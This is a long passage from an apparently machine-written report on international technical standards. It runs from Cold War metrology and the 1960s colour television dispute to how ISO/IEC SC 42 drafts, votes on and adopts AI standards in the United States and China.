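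These standards did not cut the bloc off completely. In 1968, Comecon issued directives on using the International System of Units, the modern metric system that the Metre Convention's members had adopted. In *Establishment of a single COMECON system of standards is a new stage*, Tarbeev, Ivanov and colleagues (1979) even presented the bloc's system as a development of that convention. East and West could therefore use the same units of measurement even where their product standards differed.

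Western governments limited contact through COCOM, a committee where the United States and its allies agreed on what not to sell to the Soviet bloc. Its members bargained over fine distinctions. At one meeting, according to the minutes, West Germany proposed letting governments approve exports of low-power radio links between a television camera or studio and the transmitter. Engineers could still agree on a standard with their Eastern counterparts, but COCOM could keep the Soviet bloc from buying the equipment needed to use it.

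### The colour television dispute

The failure to agree on colour television is the best-documented evidence against the idea that experts can keep technical questions apart from politics. The negotiations took place in the International Radio Consultative Committee (CCIR), part of the ITU, which could recommend a system but not impose one. Gaillard (2007), in *The CCIR, the standards and the TV sets' market in France (1948-1985)*, notes that politicians often led the delegations, which included manufacturers as well as engineers.

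The CCIR had already failed to unify black-and-white television. Between 1948 and 1951 most of continental Europe chose a 625-line picture, but Britain kept 405 lines and France 819. Britain and France were allies, so the Cold War does not explain their refusal. The Soviet Union and its allies also showed some suspicion of the West at the 1948 Stockholm meeting, where they declined to choose a system and complained that the committee's West European director and deputy director were bound to influence its work.

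By the early 1960s there were three rival colour television systems. The American one, NTSC, had been in use since 1953. It carries colour on an extra wave whose strength sets how vivid a colour is and whose timing, or phase, sets the hue. Long transmission lines could shift the phase, which critics said made faces too red or grass too green.

The West German system, PAL, which Walter Bruch developed at Telefunken, reverses part of the colour signal on every second line. If the phase is wrong by an angle ε, the hue shifts one way on one line and the opposite way on the next. The receiver averages the two, which restores the hue but multiplies the strength of the colour by cos ε. With an error of 20 degrees, the viewer sees the right hue at 94 per cent of its proper strength. The French system, SECAM, which Henri de France patented in 1956, sends half of the colour information with one line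 and half with the next. The receiver stores each half until the other arrives.

Time's *Europe* reported that only 5 per cent of the parts differed, according to engineers on the competing teams. It also cited estimates that the European market might reach 6 million sets and $4.2 billion in sales by 1970. The winning country could expect years of royalties and exports, because families kept a television for about ten years and governments were reluctant to make existing sets useless.

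When the CCIR first seriously discussed colour television, in Brussels in 1955, most members expected to adopt the American system. France kept developing its own, and PAL became a third candidate in 1962. Engineers then wrote almost 200 reports on the three systems in about two years. Nineteen countries met in London in early 1964 but still did not choose one. Electronics (1964) quoted the British Post Office as saying that many countries thought not enough work had been done to make a definitive decision.

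The next meeting was due to open in Vienna on 24 March 1965, and Eastern Europe was likely to follow the Soviet Union's choice. The Soviet government wanted colour broadcasts by 1967, the fiftieth anniversary of the Bolshevik revolution, and needed foreign equipment to meet that deadline. France sent its information minister, Alain Peyrefitte, to Moscow in January. The American company RCA sent a mobile colour studio and invited Soviet specialists to visit its plants.

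The embargo was an obstacle to RCA's bid. Two weeks before the Vienna meeting, the deputy director of the CIA, Marshall Carter, wrote to the US commerce secretary about the video tape recorders in the proposed sale. In his *Memorandum From the Deputy Director of Central Intelligence (Carter)* (1965), Carter estimated that the United States might be as much as seven years ahead in this technology. The recorders could help the Soviet Union intercept signals, develop radar and analyse data from missile tests. Carter did not oppose the sale outright, because foreigners already had a significant number of such machines.

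On 22 March France and the Soviet Union announced that they would work together to get SECAM adopted in Europe. The embargo probably weakened RCA's offer, but it can't be the whole explanation, since the French offer contained no tape recorders either, according to the head of the French team in Moscow.

According to a French official's later account, the strategy behind the deal was for the Soviet Union to commit to SECAM and bring in the other socialist countries, including East Germany. West Germany would then have to follow, and support for PAL would collapse. The first part largely worked, but West Germany stayed with PAL.

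In Vienna the Germans and Americans responded by presenting PAL and NTSC as versions of one method. On 6 April, 22 of the 43 delegations, many of them from Eastern Europe, backed SECAM. Another 12 backed PAL, 6 backed NTSC and 3 gave no opinion. The meeting reached no common recommendation.

By the time the CCIR's full assembly met in Oslo in the summer of 1966, positions had hardened. Britain had announced in March that it would use PAL, although The Spectator (1966) reported that the British had promised to reconsider if Oslo found a generally acceptable alternative. France and the Soviet Union put forward SECAM IV, a joint design closer to the German and American systems. France proposed that everyone stop work on the other systems and spend a year perfecting SECAM IV. If that failed, they would all adopt the existing French system, SECAM III. Either way the result would be a version of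 SECAM, so supporters of rival systems had little reason to agree.

Gaillard gives the Oslo result as 15 delegations for SECAM III, 12 for PAL and 3 for SECAM IV, with 6 abstaining or having no preference. These were not binding votes. Two American delegates interviewed in Haskett's *What Happened at Oslo?* (1967) recalled that the chairman asked only for "expressions of opinions". When he asked whether delegations had authority to change their position, the West Germans said they would first have to consult five or ten agencies and committees at home, which would take nearly a year. The British gave much the same answer. After a couple of weeks, a small group wrote a report describing the systems, and the CCIR recommended none of them.

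One of the two Americans, George Brown of RCA, said that each country had chosen for political reasons. Brown was not neutral, since RCA had pioneered NTSC, but French documents support his claim. The head of French broadcasting in the 1950s had described the earlier 819-line standard as a "technical bolt" that would protect the home market better than a tariff. In 1965, an adviser to Peyrefitte warned that German manufacturers could make televisions for 25 to 30 per cent less than French ones, and that a common system would expose French industry to direct competition.

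The split had both benefits and drawbacks. Imports supplied only 6 per cent of the colour sets sold in France in 1970 and 19 per cent in 1976. SECAM patents earned about 500 million francs on research that had cost 100 million, partly because PAL used some of them. But the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe built their own sets and paid no licence fees, so French firms earned little from the large market that the deal had seemed to open. Manufacturers needed separate production lines for export, and broadcasters needed converters to exchange programmes. Czechoslovak studios worked in PAL and converted their programmes to SECAM for broadcasting until 1993, according to Wikipedia's *Timeline of the introduction of color television in countries*.

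The dispute divided Western allies. France cooperated with the Soviet Union against West Germany, a fellow member of the Common Market, and used the technical work to pursue commercial and diplomatic aims.

### China's absence from ISO

China was a founding member of ISO under the Nationalist government, which lost the mainland to the Communists in 1949. Its membership ended in 1950 over unpaid dues, and the People's Republic did not join until September 1978. The world's most populous country therefore had no part in ISO's work for 28 years, though its engineers were not wholly isolated, because the People's Republic had joined the IEC in 1957.

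The sequence of events in the 1970s suggests that political rapprochement made China's cooperation on standards and measurement possible. The People's Republic took over China's seat at the United Nations in 1971, and President Richard Nixon visited Beijing in 1972. China acceded to the Metre Convention in 1977 and joined ISO in 1978, when its leaders were looking for foreign technology to modernise the economy. Full diplomatic relations with the United States followed in January 1979, a few months after China joined ISO, but the rapprochement was by then several years old. ISO's president at the time was a Soviet official, but the long quarrel between Moscow and Beijing did not keep China out.

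### What the contact produced

There is strong evidence that technical contact can continue through political crises. The IEC held its 1957 general meeting in Moscow, less than a year after Soviet troops crushed the Hungarian uprising. Comparisons of the ohm and the volt continued through the building of the Berlin Wall, the Cuban missile crisis and the invasion of Czechoslovakia. During the Second World War, the BIPM had maintained its own references in isolation. Several national standards were lost or damaged, and in 1946 metrologists used the BIPM's references as their common starting point. Still, these organisations were easy to stay in, and a country that left the comparisons would have lost information about its own measurements.

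East–West contact produced a clear, measurable improvement in metrology but not in colour television, even though the television engineers were competent and had tested the systems thoroughly. The difference lies mainly in who stood to gain. Adopting another country's television system could give that country a market for a decade or more, whereas a laboratory that corrects its volt by a few parts in a million gives no market to a rival. ISO's results are harder to judge because a long list of joint standards does not show how many were used in East–West trade, and Comecon was writing its own standards at the same time.

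There is little evidence that the work improved political relations. The Soviet Union joined ISO just as the wartime alliance was breaking down, and its membership did not slow the arms race. The French–Soviet television agreement did bring the two countries closer, but President Charles de Gaulle was already seeking better relations with Moscow and used the agreement to pursue them. The BIPM was supposed to help reconcile France and Germany, but they fought two more wars after it was founded. Nobody has traced a major easing of the Cold War to a standards committee, though personal contacts may have had effects that committee records do not show.

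AI is a harder case than most of these because its standards concern the contested technology itself. An agreed volt was useful for building a missile but did not reveal the missile's design, whereas a joint test for dangerous capabilities might reveal some of the technology being tested. AI standards on vocabulary or record-keeping are closer to the units of measurement. Advanced models are more like Carter's tape recorders, which were also commercial products with military uses in which one country believed it had a lead worth protecting.

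The metrologists' method is also hard to apply to AI. A laboratory could send a coil to Paris and get it back, and the bureau would have learned only its resistance. Anyone who receives an AI model's full files can keep a copy and run it. Developers could keep their models and exchange tests instead, but each side would then have to trust the results the other reported. The bureau avoided that problem by measuring the coils itself. A neutral tester could do nearly the same if developers gave it access to models running on the developers' own computers. But no constant of nature fixes how dangerous a model is, so the tester would have nothing like Josephson's equation to settle a disagreement.

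## How engineers from both countries agree a standard

SC 42 resolves disagreements through written comments, argument and votes, because AI engineers have no physical constant to measure against. For example, both countries worked on ISO/IEC 5392, a standard for knowledge engineering, which means putting human knowledge into a form that a computer can reason with. The editor, Ruiqi Li, came from a Chinese standards institute, and the working group that drafted the text had a Chinese convenor. SC 42, which oversaw the working group, had an American chair and secretariat.

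SC 42 agreed in April 2020 to put the proposal to a vote and approved the project plan that October, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1. The IEC announced the finished standard in April 2024.

The procedure has changed since then. In May 2026 ISO (2026) told its committees that one rulebook would replace the existing ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1, and the separate supplement for JTC 1 from 5 October. Under the new edition, published by ISO/IEC (2026), a project like Li's would pass through these stages:

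| Stage | Text | Who acts | What the text needs to move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | New work item proposal | P-members vote, normally over 12 weeks | Two-thirds in favour, and experts from at least five P-members |
| Preparatory | Working draft | Experts write it in a working group | Consensus in the group |
| Committee | Committee draft | Committee members comment for 8 to 16 weeks | Consensus among P-members, as judged by the chair |
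| Enquiry | Draft International Standard | All national bodies may vote, over 12 weeks | Two-thirds of P-members' votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| Approval | Final draft International Standard | All national bodies may vote, over 6 weeks | The same two thresholds |
| Publication | International Standard | The central office corrects errors and publishes | Nothing further |

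The standard periods for voting and comment add up to 38 weeks. ISO cancels a project that does not reach the approval stage within 36 months, although the committee can ask for one extension of up to a year.

### The proposal and the working draft

A national body, another committee or a liaison organisation can propose a standard. The proposer explains why the work is needed, supplies at least an outline of the text and nominates a project leader. Management system standards also need a separate study to justify them. For one of these, ISO/IEC 42001, SC 42 set up an advisory group in October 2019 and approved the study six months later.

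P-members then vote by correspondence. A national body that votes against the proposal must give a reason or its vote does not count, but the secretariat is not allowed to judge whether the reason is good. In a committee as large as SC 42, at least five of the P-members in favour must also name experts to do the work. A Chinese or American proposal therefore needs at least four other countries to commit experts.

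ISO enforces this kind of minimum. In June 2026 its technical management board, which oversees the committees, refused to waive it for a proposed safety standard on die-casting machines. The main manufacturers are in China, Germany, Italy and Japan, but fewer than half of those countries had committed experts. Ohde (2026), who sits on the board for Japan, reports the case in *第96回 ISO/TMB（技術管理評議会）結果報告*.

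Once the members accept a proposal, a working group writes the first draft. National bodies appoint the experts, who act in a personal capacity. An American engineer can therefore side with a Chinese colleague on a definition without asking ANSI first, though the engineer's employer may have a view. The convenor, project leader and editor must set aside their national positions. The group revises the text until it reaches consensus, without holding a vote. To expand the scope substantially, it needs the support of two-thirds of the P-members voting.

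### Comments and consensus

National positions formally enter the process at the committee draft stage. The secretariat sends the draft to all members of SC 42, and each national body collects views from experts in its country, usually through a mirror committee. The national body then submits comments, typically in a table that gives the clause, the objection and the proposed new wording.

Suppose the Chinese body wants the term "knowledge graph" to include graphs that software builds automatically, while the American body wants to limit it to graphs that people have checked. Each proposes wording for the same clause. The working group might define the broad term and add a narrower one for checked graphs, which would give each side most of what it wanted. The group could also reject either proposal, but the committee has to respond to every comment.

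The chair decides when the P-members have reached consensus, after consulting the committee manager and, if necessary, the project leader. An objection counts as sustained opposition only if an important part of the interests concerned maintains it in minuted meetings. The leadership must then try in good faith to resolve it, but can record the objection and go ahead if that fails. When it is unclear whether a revised draft has consensus, a two-thirds vote of the P-members can be enough.

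SC 42's American chair has considerable discretion, including the power to skip the committee draft when the experts already agree. But other members can slow the process. If the secretariat proposes to send a committee draft straight to the enquiry vote, any two P-members can force a meeting to discuss it, so China would need only one partner to do this.

### The two votes on the text

Every national body may vote on the enquiry draft, even if it does not belong to SC 42. A P-member that misses a ballot is sent a reminder. If it gives no satisfactory answer within four weeks, it becomes an observer and must wait a year before asking to return. Abstaining counts as taking part, so a country with no agreed position can abstain and remain a P-member.

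A national body cannot vote yes on condition that the committee changes the text. If it finds the draft unacceptable, it has to vote no and submit technical comments. When the comments are not clearly technical, the committee manager contacts the national body within two weeks, and if the two cannot agree, the management board takes up the matter. Committees may not formally discuss a draft at meetings while members are voting on it, though this rule does not prevent delegates from lobbying each other privately.

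After the vote, the working group goes through the comments. If the draft passes without technical changes, it can go straight to publication. If it passes but needs technical changes, the group revises it, and the national bodies usually vote on a final draft. In that vote they can only accept or reject the text, and they have to hold any further technical proposals for the next edition.

The chair can send a failed enquiry draft back for comments or to another vote, or turn it into a draft Technical Specification, a less authoritative document that needs only a two-thirds majority of the P-members voting. ISO and IEC allow competing Technical Specifications, provided none conflicts with an existing International Standard. American and Chinese experts who could not agree on a single test method might therefore each publish their own, if each method had enough support. This would avoid a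 deadlock but leave users with two systems, as happened with colour television.

### Working out a vote

Suppose 40 P-members vote on an enquiry draft, with no abstentions and no votes from other national bodies. The draft has to pass two tests:

- Two-thirds of 40 is 26.7, so at least 27 P-members must vote in favour.
- A quarter of 40 is 10, so no more than 10 may vote against, which leaves at least 30 in favour.

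The second test is harder to pass, and 11 negative votes are enough to block the draft. In its monthly bulletin, ISO (2026) summarises the requirement as approval by at least 75 per cent of the members voting. That is correct for this case, but the two-thirds test counts only the votes of P-members, while the quarter test counts those of every national body that votes.

| Votes cast | P-members needed in favour under the two-thirds test | Negative votes allowed under the quarter test | P-members needed to block |
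|---|---|---|---|
| 40 P-members | 27 | 10 | 11 |
| 49 P-members | 33 | 12 | 13 |
| 20 P-members, with 20 abstaining | 14 | 5 | 6 |
| 40 P-members and 20 others, all 20 in favour | 27 | 15 | 14 |

Abstentions strengthen a small group of opponents because they reduce the number of votes counted. Support from other national bodies weakens opponents, but only until the two-thirds rule becomes stricter than the quarter test. In the last row, the quarter test would allow 15 negative votes, but 14 from P-members are enough to fail the two-thirds rule.

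The requirement for technical comments can also decide a close vote. If 11 of the 40 vote no and one of them gives no technical comments, that vote is not counted. This leaves 10 of 39 against, which is still more than a quarter. If two of them give none, 9 of 38 are against and the draft passes.

Neither the United States nor China can pass or block a draft alone. In the 40-vote example, each would need ten other countries to block a draft, and together they would need nine. European countries have more power if they vote together. ISO/IEC JTC 1 listed 25 P-members for its São Paulo plenary in May 2026, ten of them from the European Union. If all 25 voted on a draft standard, seven votes against would block it, so the EU members could block it without outside support.

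Starting a project is easier than finishing one. A proposal has to pass the two-thirds test but not the quarter test, so it can be approved with 13 of 40 votes against it. If the same 13 countries still objected at the enquiry stage, the draft would fail, so the experts have to win over some of the early opponents while they write, or at least persuade them to abstain.

In June 2026 the management board also changed how to count votes on texts from joint working groups, which two or more committees run together. According to Ohde, only the lead committee's P-members had counted towards the two-thirds test, while the partner committees' P-members counted only towards the quarter test. P-members of all the committees involved now count towards both, but each country counts only once, so the United States and China gain no extra vote by sitting on several of the committees. The change matters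 for SC 42 because it has more joint groups than ordinary ones.

A country that loses can appeal within eight weeks, first to JTC 1, then to the management board and finally to the ISO or IEC governing board. An appeal about a draft must raise a question of principle or argue that the text could damage the reputation of ISO or IEC. Work continues during an appeal, up to and including the final vote.

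Most appeals can end in compromise. In February 2026, Australia and Canada appealed against a proposed guideline on managing risks and opportunities, saying it overlapped with ISO's existing risk standard. The board let the project continue because the members had voted for it, but told the working group to address the comments about overlap and report back.

### Who holds the offices

SC 42's 2025 business plan lists an American chair, Wael William Diab, and an American committee manager, Heather Benko. It also lists convenors for five working groups. The convenors for foundational standards and trustworthiness are from Ireland, the one for data is from the United States, the one for use cases is from Japan, and the one for computational approaches is from China. SC 42's convenors for its six active joint working groups come from Britain, Japan, Italy, France, Switzerland and Ireland.

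These officers influence which problems get attention and how quickly. ANSI's secretariat circulates drafts, compiles comments and proposes next steps, and a convenor decides how a group spends its time. SC 42 appoints convenors for terms of up to three years, with no limit on the number of terms, so Ning Sun could lead China's group for as long as the committee keeps reappointing Sun. The offices carry no extra votes, and the chair cannot vote or serve as a national delegate to the same committee.

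Editors also have influence because they turn the group's decisions into text, although they must follow its instructions. When SC 42 renewed 11 editing appointments in October 2020, four went to people from Britain, one to a person from China and none to an American.

The chair will probably change soon. The rules limit a person to nine years as chair of the same committee, and Diab will have passed that limit by the end of 2027. ANSI will nominate a successor, whom JTC 1 must approve by a two-thirds vote. The new rulebook encourages secretariats to consider candidates from other countries but does not require them to.

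Americans will also hold the senior posts in JTC 1, SC 42's parent committee. ANSI already provides its secretariat, and ANSI's nominee, Laura Lindsay, will chair it from 2027 to 2029, according to ISO's *Resolutions adopted by the Technical Management Board in 2026* (2026). A Chinese appeal against an SC 42 decision would therefore go first to another committee with American officers, although JTC 1's P-members would decide the appeal.

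China and the United States both sit on ISO's 15-member technical management board, but a seat does not guarantee that a country's proposals succeed. In June the board declined China's proposal for a new committee on industrial clusters, which are groups of related companies in one area. It suggested giving the topic to an existing committee on innovation management instead, pending a consultation of all ISO members.

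SC 42 grew from 31 P-members and 16 observers in ISO's December 2020 listing to 49 and 26 in the 2025 business plan. At least a third of the member countries are developing countries. The larger membership makes it harder for any one country to organise a veto, because blocking a draft takes twelve partners when 49 P-members vote, compared with seven when 31 vote. By mid-2026 ISO listed 26 outside organisations with the fullest form of liaison, up from 23 in the business plan. These organisations can propose work and send experts, but they cannot vote.

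ISO/IEC JTC 1 reported that members at its Chengdu plenary in November 2025 set up a group to study neuromorphic computing, which uses hardware modelled on the brain, and authorised a workshop on intelligent uncrewed systems. China and the United States were again listed as participating members (P-members) at the next plenary, held in São Paulo from 4 to 8 May 2026. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *2026 Q2 Newsletter* (2026) reports that the São Paulo plenary gave SC 39, the subcommittee on sustainability and data centres, a project on resource-efficient software, to be done with SC 42 and a third subcommittee.

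### Working together in the room

American and Chinese delegates can say little in public about how they work together. ISO and IEC do not let journalists attend meetings, and participants may not comment publicly on other participants' statements or positions. Any recording is confidential, and the secretary must destroy it once the minutes are approved. These rules let an engineer concede a point without the press reporting it. They also make it hard for outsiders to check claims that the two countries' experts get on well.

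Ohde's report is a first-hand account of a meeting that members from both countries attended, though this was ISO's management board, not SC 42. Disruption in the Middle East had forced the board to shorten its March meeting, and Ohde describes an active discussion at this later one, held almost entirely in person. The report gives the arguments and results in some detail but does not include what the American or Chinese member argued.

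SC 42's records show what the committee agreed more clearly than how it reached agreement. *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2024) lists 34 resolutions adopted at the October 2024 plenary in Versailles, all unanimously unless the text notes otherwise. Many plenary resolutions cover routine matters such as appointments and liaisons, and delegates may have settled the difficult ones beforehand.

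Lists of officers show who has had to work together. Qun Zhang of China was secretary of the use-case group, which had a Japanese convenor. Li edited ISO/IEC 5392 in a committee with an American chair, and later presented the standard at an SC 42 workshop opened by Diab. Li also chairs a knowledge engineering standards committee and two working groups at the IEEE, according to the biography in ISO/IEC JTC 1's *ISO/IEC AI workshop sessions on 04 and 06 December*. An American who knows Li from one organisation may well meet Li again in the other.

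Practical rules help keep these contacts going. Hosts should choose places where entry restrictions do not significantly limit attendance, and offer remote access where they can. Committees must announce an in-person meeting at least 16 weeks ahead, partly to allow time for visas. A Chinese expert who cannot get a visa for an American meeting can often still take part remotely, but misses the conversations over coffee and dinner where delegates can test a compromise.

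### How the IEEE and the ITU decide

The IEEE gives votes to people or organisations instead of countries. Its standards board authorises a project, a working group writes the draft, and a balloting group votes on it. Each person in the balloting group has one vote in an individual project, and each company, university or public agency has one in an entity project. At least 75 per cent of the group must return a ballot, and at least 75 per cent of those voting yes or no must approve the draft. The group then considers the comments and may vote again on the changes.

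With 40 yes-or-no votes, 11 negative votes block an IEEE draft, the same number as in the SC 42 example. In SC 42 those votes must come from 11 countries, but in an IEEE entity project they could all come from companies in one country. Under its rules, IEEE seeks to balance interests such as producers and users, not nations. A government with many interested companies can therefore have more influence in IEEE than in SC 42 if those companies agree, but competitors from the same country often want different standards.

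The ITU is closer to ordinary diplomacy. Companies can help write its telecommunications standards, called Recommendations, but governments have the final say when a text is contested. For a mainly technical text, the ITU normally uses a fast procedure that starts with a four-week call for comments. If a dispute over the text reaches a meeting of the responsible study group, at least two governments must oppose the text to block its approval.

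Texts with policy or regulatory implications follow a slower procedure. The ITU first consults its member governments, and the study group can consider approval only if at least 70 per cent of those replying agree. The group can then approve the text only if no government at the meeting opposes it, so either the United States or China could block it alone.

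## What the AI standards say and how each country uses them

The United States and China have both adopted ISO/IEC 42001, SC 42's management standard, as a national standard without changing its requirements. They follow SC 42's other work less closely. China has rewritten some of the texts for its own purposes, American companies often start from a domestic framework instead, and both governments have added rules that did not come from the international standards committees.

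### Terminology

SC 42 published ISO/IEC 22989, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology*, in July 2022 to give later AI standards a common vocabulary. The standard defines an AI system as an "engineered system that generates outputs such as content, forecasts, recommendations or decisions" for a set of "human-defined objectives". It defines artificial intelligence only as the discipline of researching and developing such systems. This let the committee replace its five competing definitions without deciding what intelligence is or how capable a program must be to have it.

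The definition of autonomy covers only systems that can change their own goal or intended field of use without outside intervention, control or supervision. A driverless taxi that chooses its own route is merely automated. It would be autonomous only if it could also switch itself to some other goal or use. Engineers can use this vocabulary to describe very capable machines without agreeing on whether any of them is truly independent. It is less useful for describing a system that picks up a goal during training that nobody chose.

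The definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) is even looser. It covers any AI system that handles a broad range of tasks with "a satisfactory level of performance". A note gives a stronger sense, in which the system can do every task a human can. Today's large general-purpose models probably meet the main definition already, although SC 42's business plan treats AGI as a possible future topic.

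Japan, India, Brazil and Australia have adopted the international AI terminology standard, ISO/IEC 22989, without changes, according to a catalogue entry for ISO/IEC (2022). China published its own terminology standard, GB/T 41867, three months after the international one. GB marks a Chinese national standard, and T means its use is voluntary. The Chinese standard, *Information technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation, 2022), defines AI as a discipline in nearly the same way as the international one but adds terms for hardware, such as AI servers and clusters. Its drafters included IBM's Chinese subsidiary and the Chinese military's National University of Defense Technology.

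The US Code has its own definition of AI, which Saint Louis University reproduces. Australian Government Architecture's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* quotes the definition from the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries that includes the United States but not China.

| Source | What it defines | Objectives | Independence from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989 | Engineered system | Human-defined | Varying levels of automation |
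| China's GB/T 41867 | Engineered system | Human-defined | Different levels of automation |
| US Code | Machine-based system | Human-defined | Not mentioned |
| OECD | Machine-based system | Explicit or implicit | Varying levels of autonomy and adaptiveness |

On this point the Chinese standard is closer to SC 42's text than the OECD's definition is. American officials also have more than one definition to choose from. One is in the glossary of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency responsible for measurement and technical guidance. Its entry for "artificial intelligence" includes any artificial system that performs tasks in unpredictable circumstances "without significant human oversight", or that can learn from experience.

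### Risk management

ISO/IEC 23894, which SC 42 published in 2023, applies ISO 31000, an older and more general standard, to AI. ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives and sets out a cycle for managing it. An organisation decides what it is assessing and how much risk it will accept. It then identifies what could go wrong, estimates likelihood and consequences, and decides which risks need treatment. Afterwards it monitors the results, keeps records and consults the people affected. ISO/IEC 23894 follows the same cycle and adds material on AI, such as the risks from poor training data or from a system whose decisions nobody can explain.

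Both documents are guidance, so an auditor cannot certify a company against them. They also define risk relative to objectives that the organisation chooses, so a developer that lists public safety among its objectives will look for dangers to the public. ISO/IEC 23894 suggests safety and fairness as objectives but does not specify how much weight to give them.

ISO/IEC 42001 turns this advice into requirements that an auditor can check. The clauses run in a fixed order, as the contents of the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), the Chinese edition, show. Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applications. To meet the standard, it would have to:

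- decide which products and offices the system covers, and what applicants, employers and regulators expect of it;
- have its top managers adopt an AI policy and assign responsibility for carrying it out;
- set criteria for acceptable risk, assess the software against them and plan how to treat the risks it finds;
- assess separately how the software could affect applicants and society;
- provide trained staff, money and records;
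- carry out the plans, and repeat the assessments when the software changes significantly;
- monitor the results, run internal audits and report to top management;
- correct failures and deal with their causes.

An annex lists 38 controls on matters such as data, suppliers and what the company tells users. The company must compare its own measures with this list and justify any control it leaves out. An outside auditor first reviews the documents and then checks whether staff follow them. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year.

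SC 42 has since added ISO/IEC 42005, a guide to the impact assessment. A company using it for the ranking software would consider both intended uses and other foreseeable ones, such as an employer relying on the ranking to reject people automatically.

ISO/IEC 42001 sets no requirements for the model itself, so two certified companies can accept very different risks, as long as each has set its own risk criteria and followed them. Countries probably found the standard easier to agree on because none had to accept another's idea of a safe model.

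### Testing and robustness

The ISO/IEC 42119 series, *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI*, deals with the AI system itself. Part 2, which reached the publication stage in August 2025, matches testing techniques to the stages of a system's life, from design to retirement. It takes many of these techniques from an existing software testing series and explains how to use AI performance measures with them.

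Ordinary software tests compare a program's output with a known correct answer, but AI testers often have no such answer. One alternative is metamorphic testing, which checks how two outputs relate. For example, a tester may not know the right risk score for a loan applicant, but does know that changing the applicant's name should not change the score. If it does, the test has found a fault.

The series is unfinished. In 2025, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 planned to complete, within about three years, an introduction and a part on machine learning systems that stop learning once in use. It expected work on systems that keep learning, and on testing tools, to take five years or more.

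Robustness has its own series, ISO/IEC 24029, which covers neural networks, the layered mathematical models behind most current AI. Robustness here means that a system keeps up its performance when conditions change. The first part describes three approaches: statistical measurement on a set of examples, trials in realistic conditions, and formal methods, which use mathematical proof. The second part explains the formal methods. One property they can establish is stability. A classifier *f* is stable around an input *x* if

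*f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) for every *x*′ within distance *ε* of *x*.

For example, suppose a very simple fraud detector flags a payment when 2*a* − *b* is above zero, where *a* and *b* are two measurements. A payment with *a* = 3 and *b* = 4 scores 2, so the detector flags it. If each measurement can be wrong by up to *ε*, the lowest possible score is

2(3 − *ε*) − (4 + *ε*) = 2 − 3*ε*.

The decision therefore cannot change as long as *ε* is below two-thirds. The calculation covers every payment in that range, whereas testing a thousand of them would only suggest that the decision is stable. Proofs become much harder for networks with billions of adjustable numbers, and it is unclear what distance *ε* should measure when the input is a conversation. An American and a Chinese laboratory could check each other's stability proofs for a small network fairly easily, but for a frontier chatbot they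 would have to test samples of questions instead and argue about which ones to include.

### IEEE's ethics standards

The IEEE began its 7000 series in the mid-2010s, before SC 42 existed. IEEE 7000-2021 describes how a design team should identify the values of the people a product affects, rank those values, and turn them into requirements that engineers can trace through the design. A team building a care robot, for example, might turn "dignity" into a requirement that the camera switch off in the bathroom. ISO and IEC later adopted the standard.

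Other standards in the series are closer to tests. IEEE 7001 sets levels of transparency, from zero to five, for groups such as users and accident investigators, so a buyer can ask for a robot that records enough to reach a given level. IEEE 7003 deals with algorithmic bias and IEEE 7009 with systems that must fail safely. The IEEE does not decide whose values should take priority when the people consulted disagree, so an American and a Chinese team could both follow IEEE 7000 properly and design products with opposite rules on surveillance.

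Chinese participants have been more prominent in the IEEE's technical AI projects. The Chinese online bank WeBank led work on IEEE 3652.1, a guide to federated learning, in which organisations train a shared model without handing over their data. Ant Group, the payments company, led a standard on shared machine learning inside protected hardware. Both standards solve a commercial problem for the companies that proposed them and don't require agreement on values.

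### Use in the United States

INCITS, which runs American participation in most of JTC 1's work, published the US edition of ISO/IEC 42001. INCITS's *Information Technology* (2024) describes it as an identical national adoption. The standard is voluntary, and many American companies start instead with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, released in January 2023.

The NIST framework is also voluntary. It divides the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST adapted its definition of an AI system from both ISO/IEC 22989 and the OECD, and chose the OECD's word "autonomy" over SC 42's "automation". It has also published crosswalks, which are tables that match parts of the framework to clauses of ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42001. A company that has written an AI policy for its ISO certificate can use the crosswalk to see where that policy also helps under "govern". The tables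 show that two documents cover the same subject, but not that a company that satisfies one also satisfies the other.

Leading developers have sought certificates anyway, largely because business customers ask for them. Amazon Web Services obtained one in November 2024 for four of its AI services, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced one in January 2025. A certificate covers how a company manages AI within a stated scope, and the auditor does not test whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

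State law could give ISO/IEC 42001 more force. Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, gave a company a defence if it found and fixed a violation and also followed the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or something comparable. Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) report in *Aiming for AI Interoperability* that a task force was working on changes to that law by late 2025. They found no federal law or regulation at that time that applied to systems such as large language models.

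### Use in China

The Chinese edition of ISO/IEC 42001, GB/T 45081, was published and took effect on 28 November 2024. The foreword lists only one kind of change, a shorter title to match other Chinese standards. Huawei, Alibaba Cloud, Ant Group and the Chinese arm of the American company Rockwell Automation helped prepare the Chinese edition. The first listed drafter, Sun Ning, appears to be the Ning Sun who leads SC 42's working group on computational approaches.

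GB/T 45081 takes its terms from ISO/IEC 22989 rather than from China's own terminology standard, so a Chinese company seeking a certificate works with the international vocabulary. This should cause little trouble, since its main definitions nearly match the Chinese ones.

The committee behind most of these texts is China's national counterpart to SC 42. Its secretariat is at the China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), according to the *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025) by SESEC, a European office that follows Chinese standards work. CESI's testing and certification companies, which have a commercial interest in checking compliance with GB/T 45081, also helped draft it.

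China has adapted the international standards more in risk management. GB/T 46347, which took effect in October 2025, grades how well an organisation manages AI risk, from an initial level up to an "optimization" level. SESEC's *SAC/SC42 (Artificial Intelligence) April Updates* (2026) lists its three main sources: the Chinese edition of ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894, and the AI Safety Governance Framework from TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee. Assessors score six areas, including planning, communication and treatment, and each area corresponds fairly closely to a step in the ISO risk management cycle.

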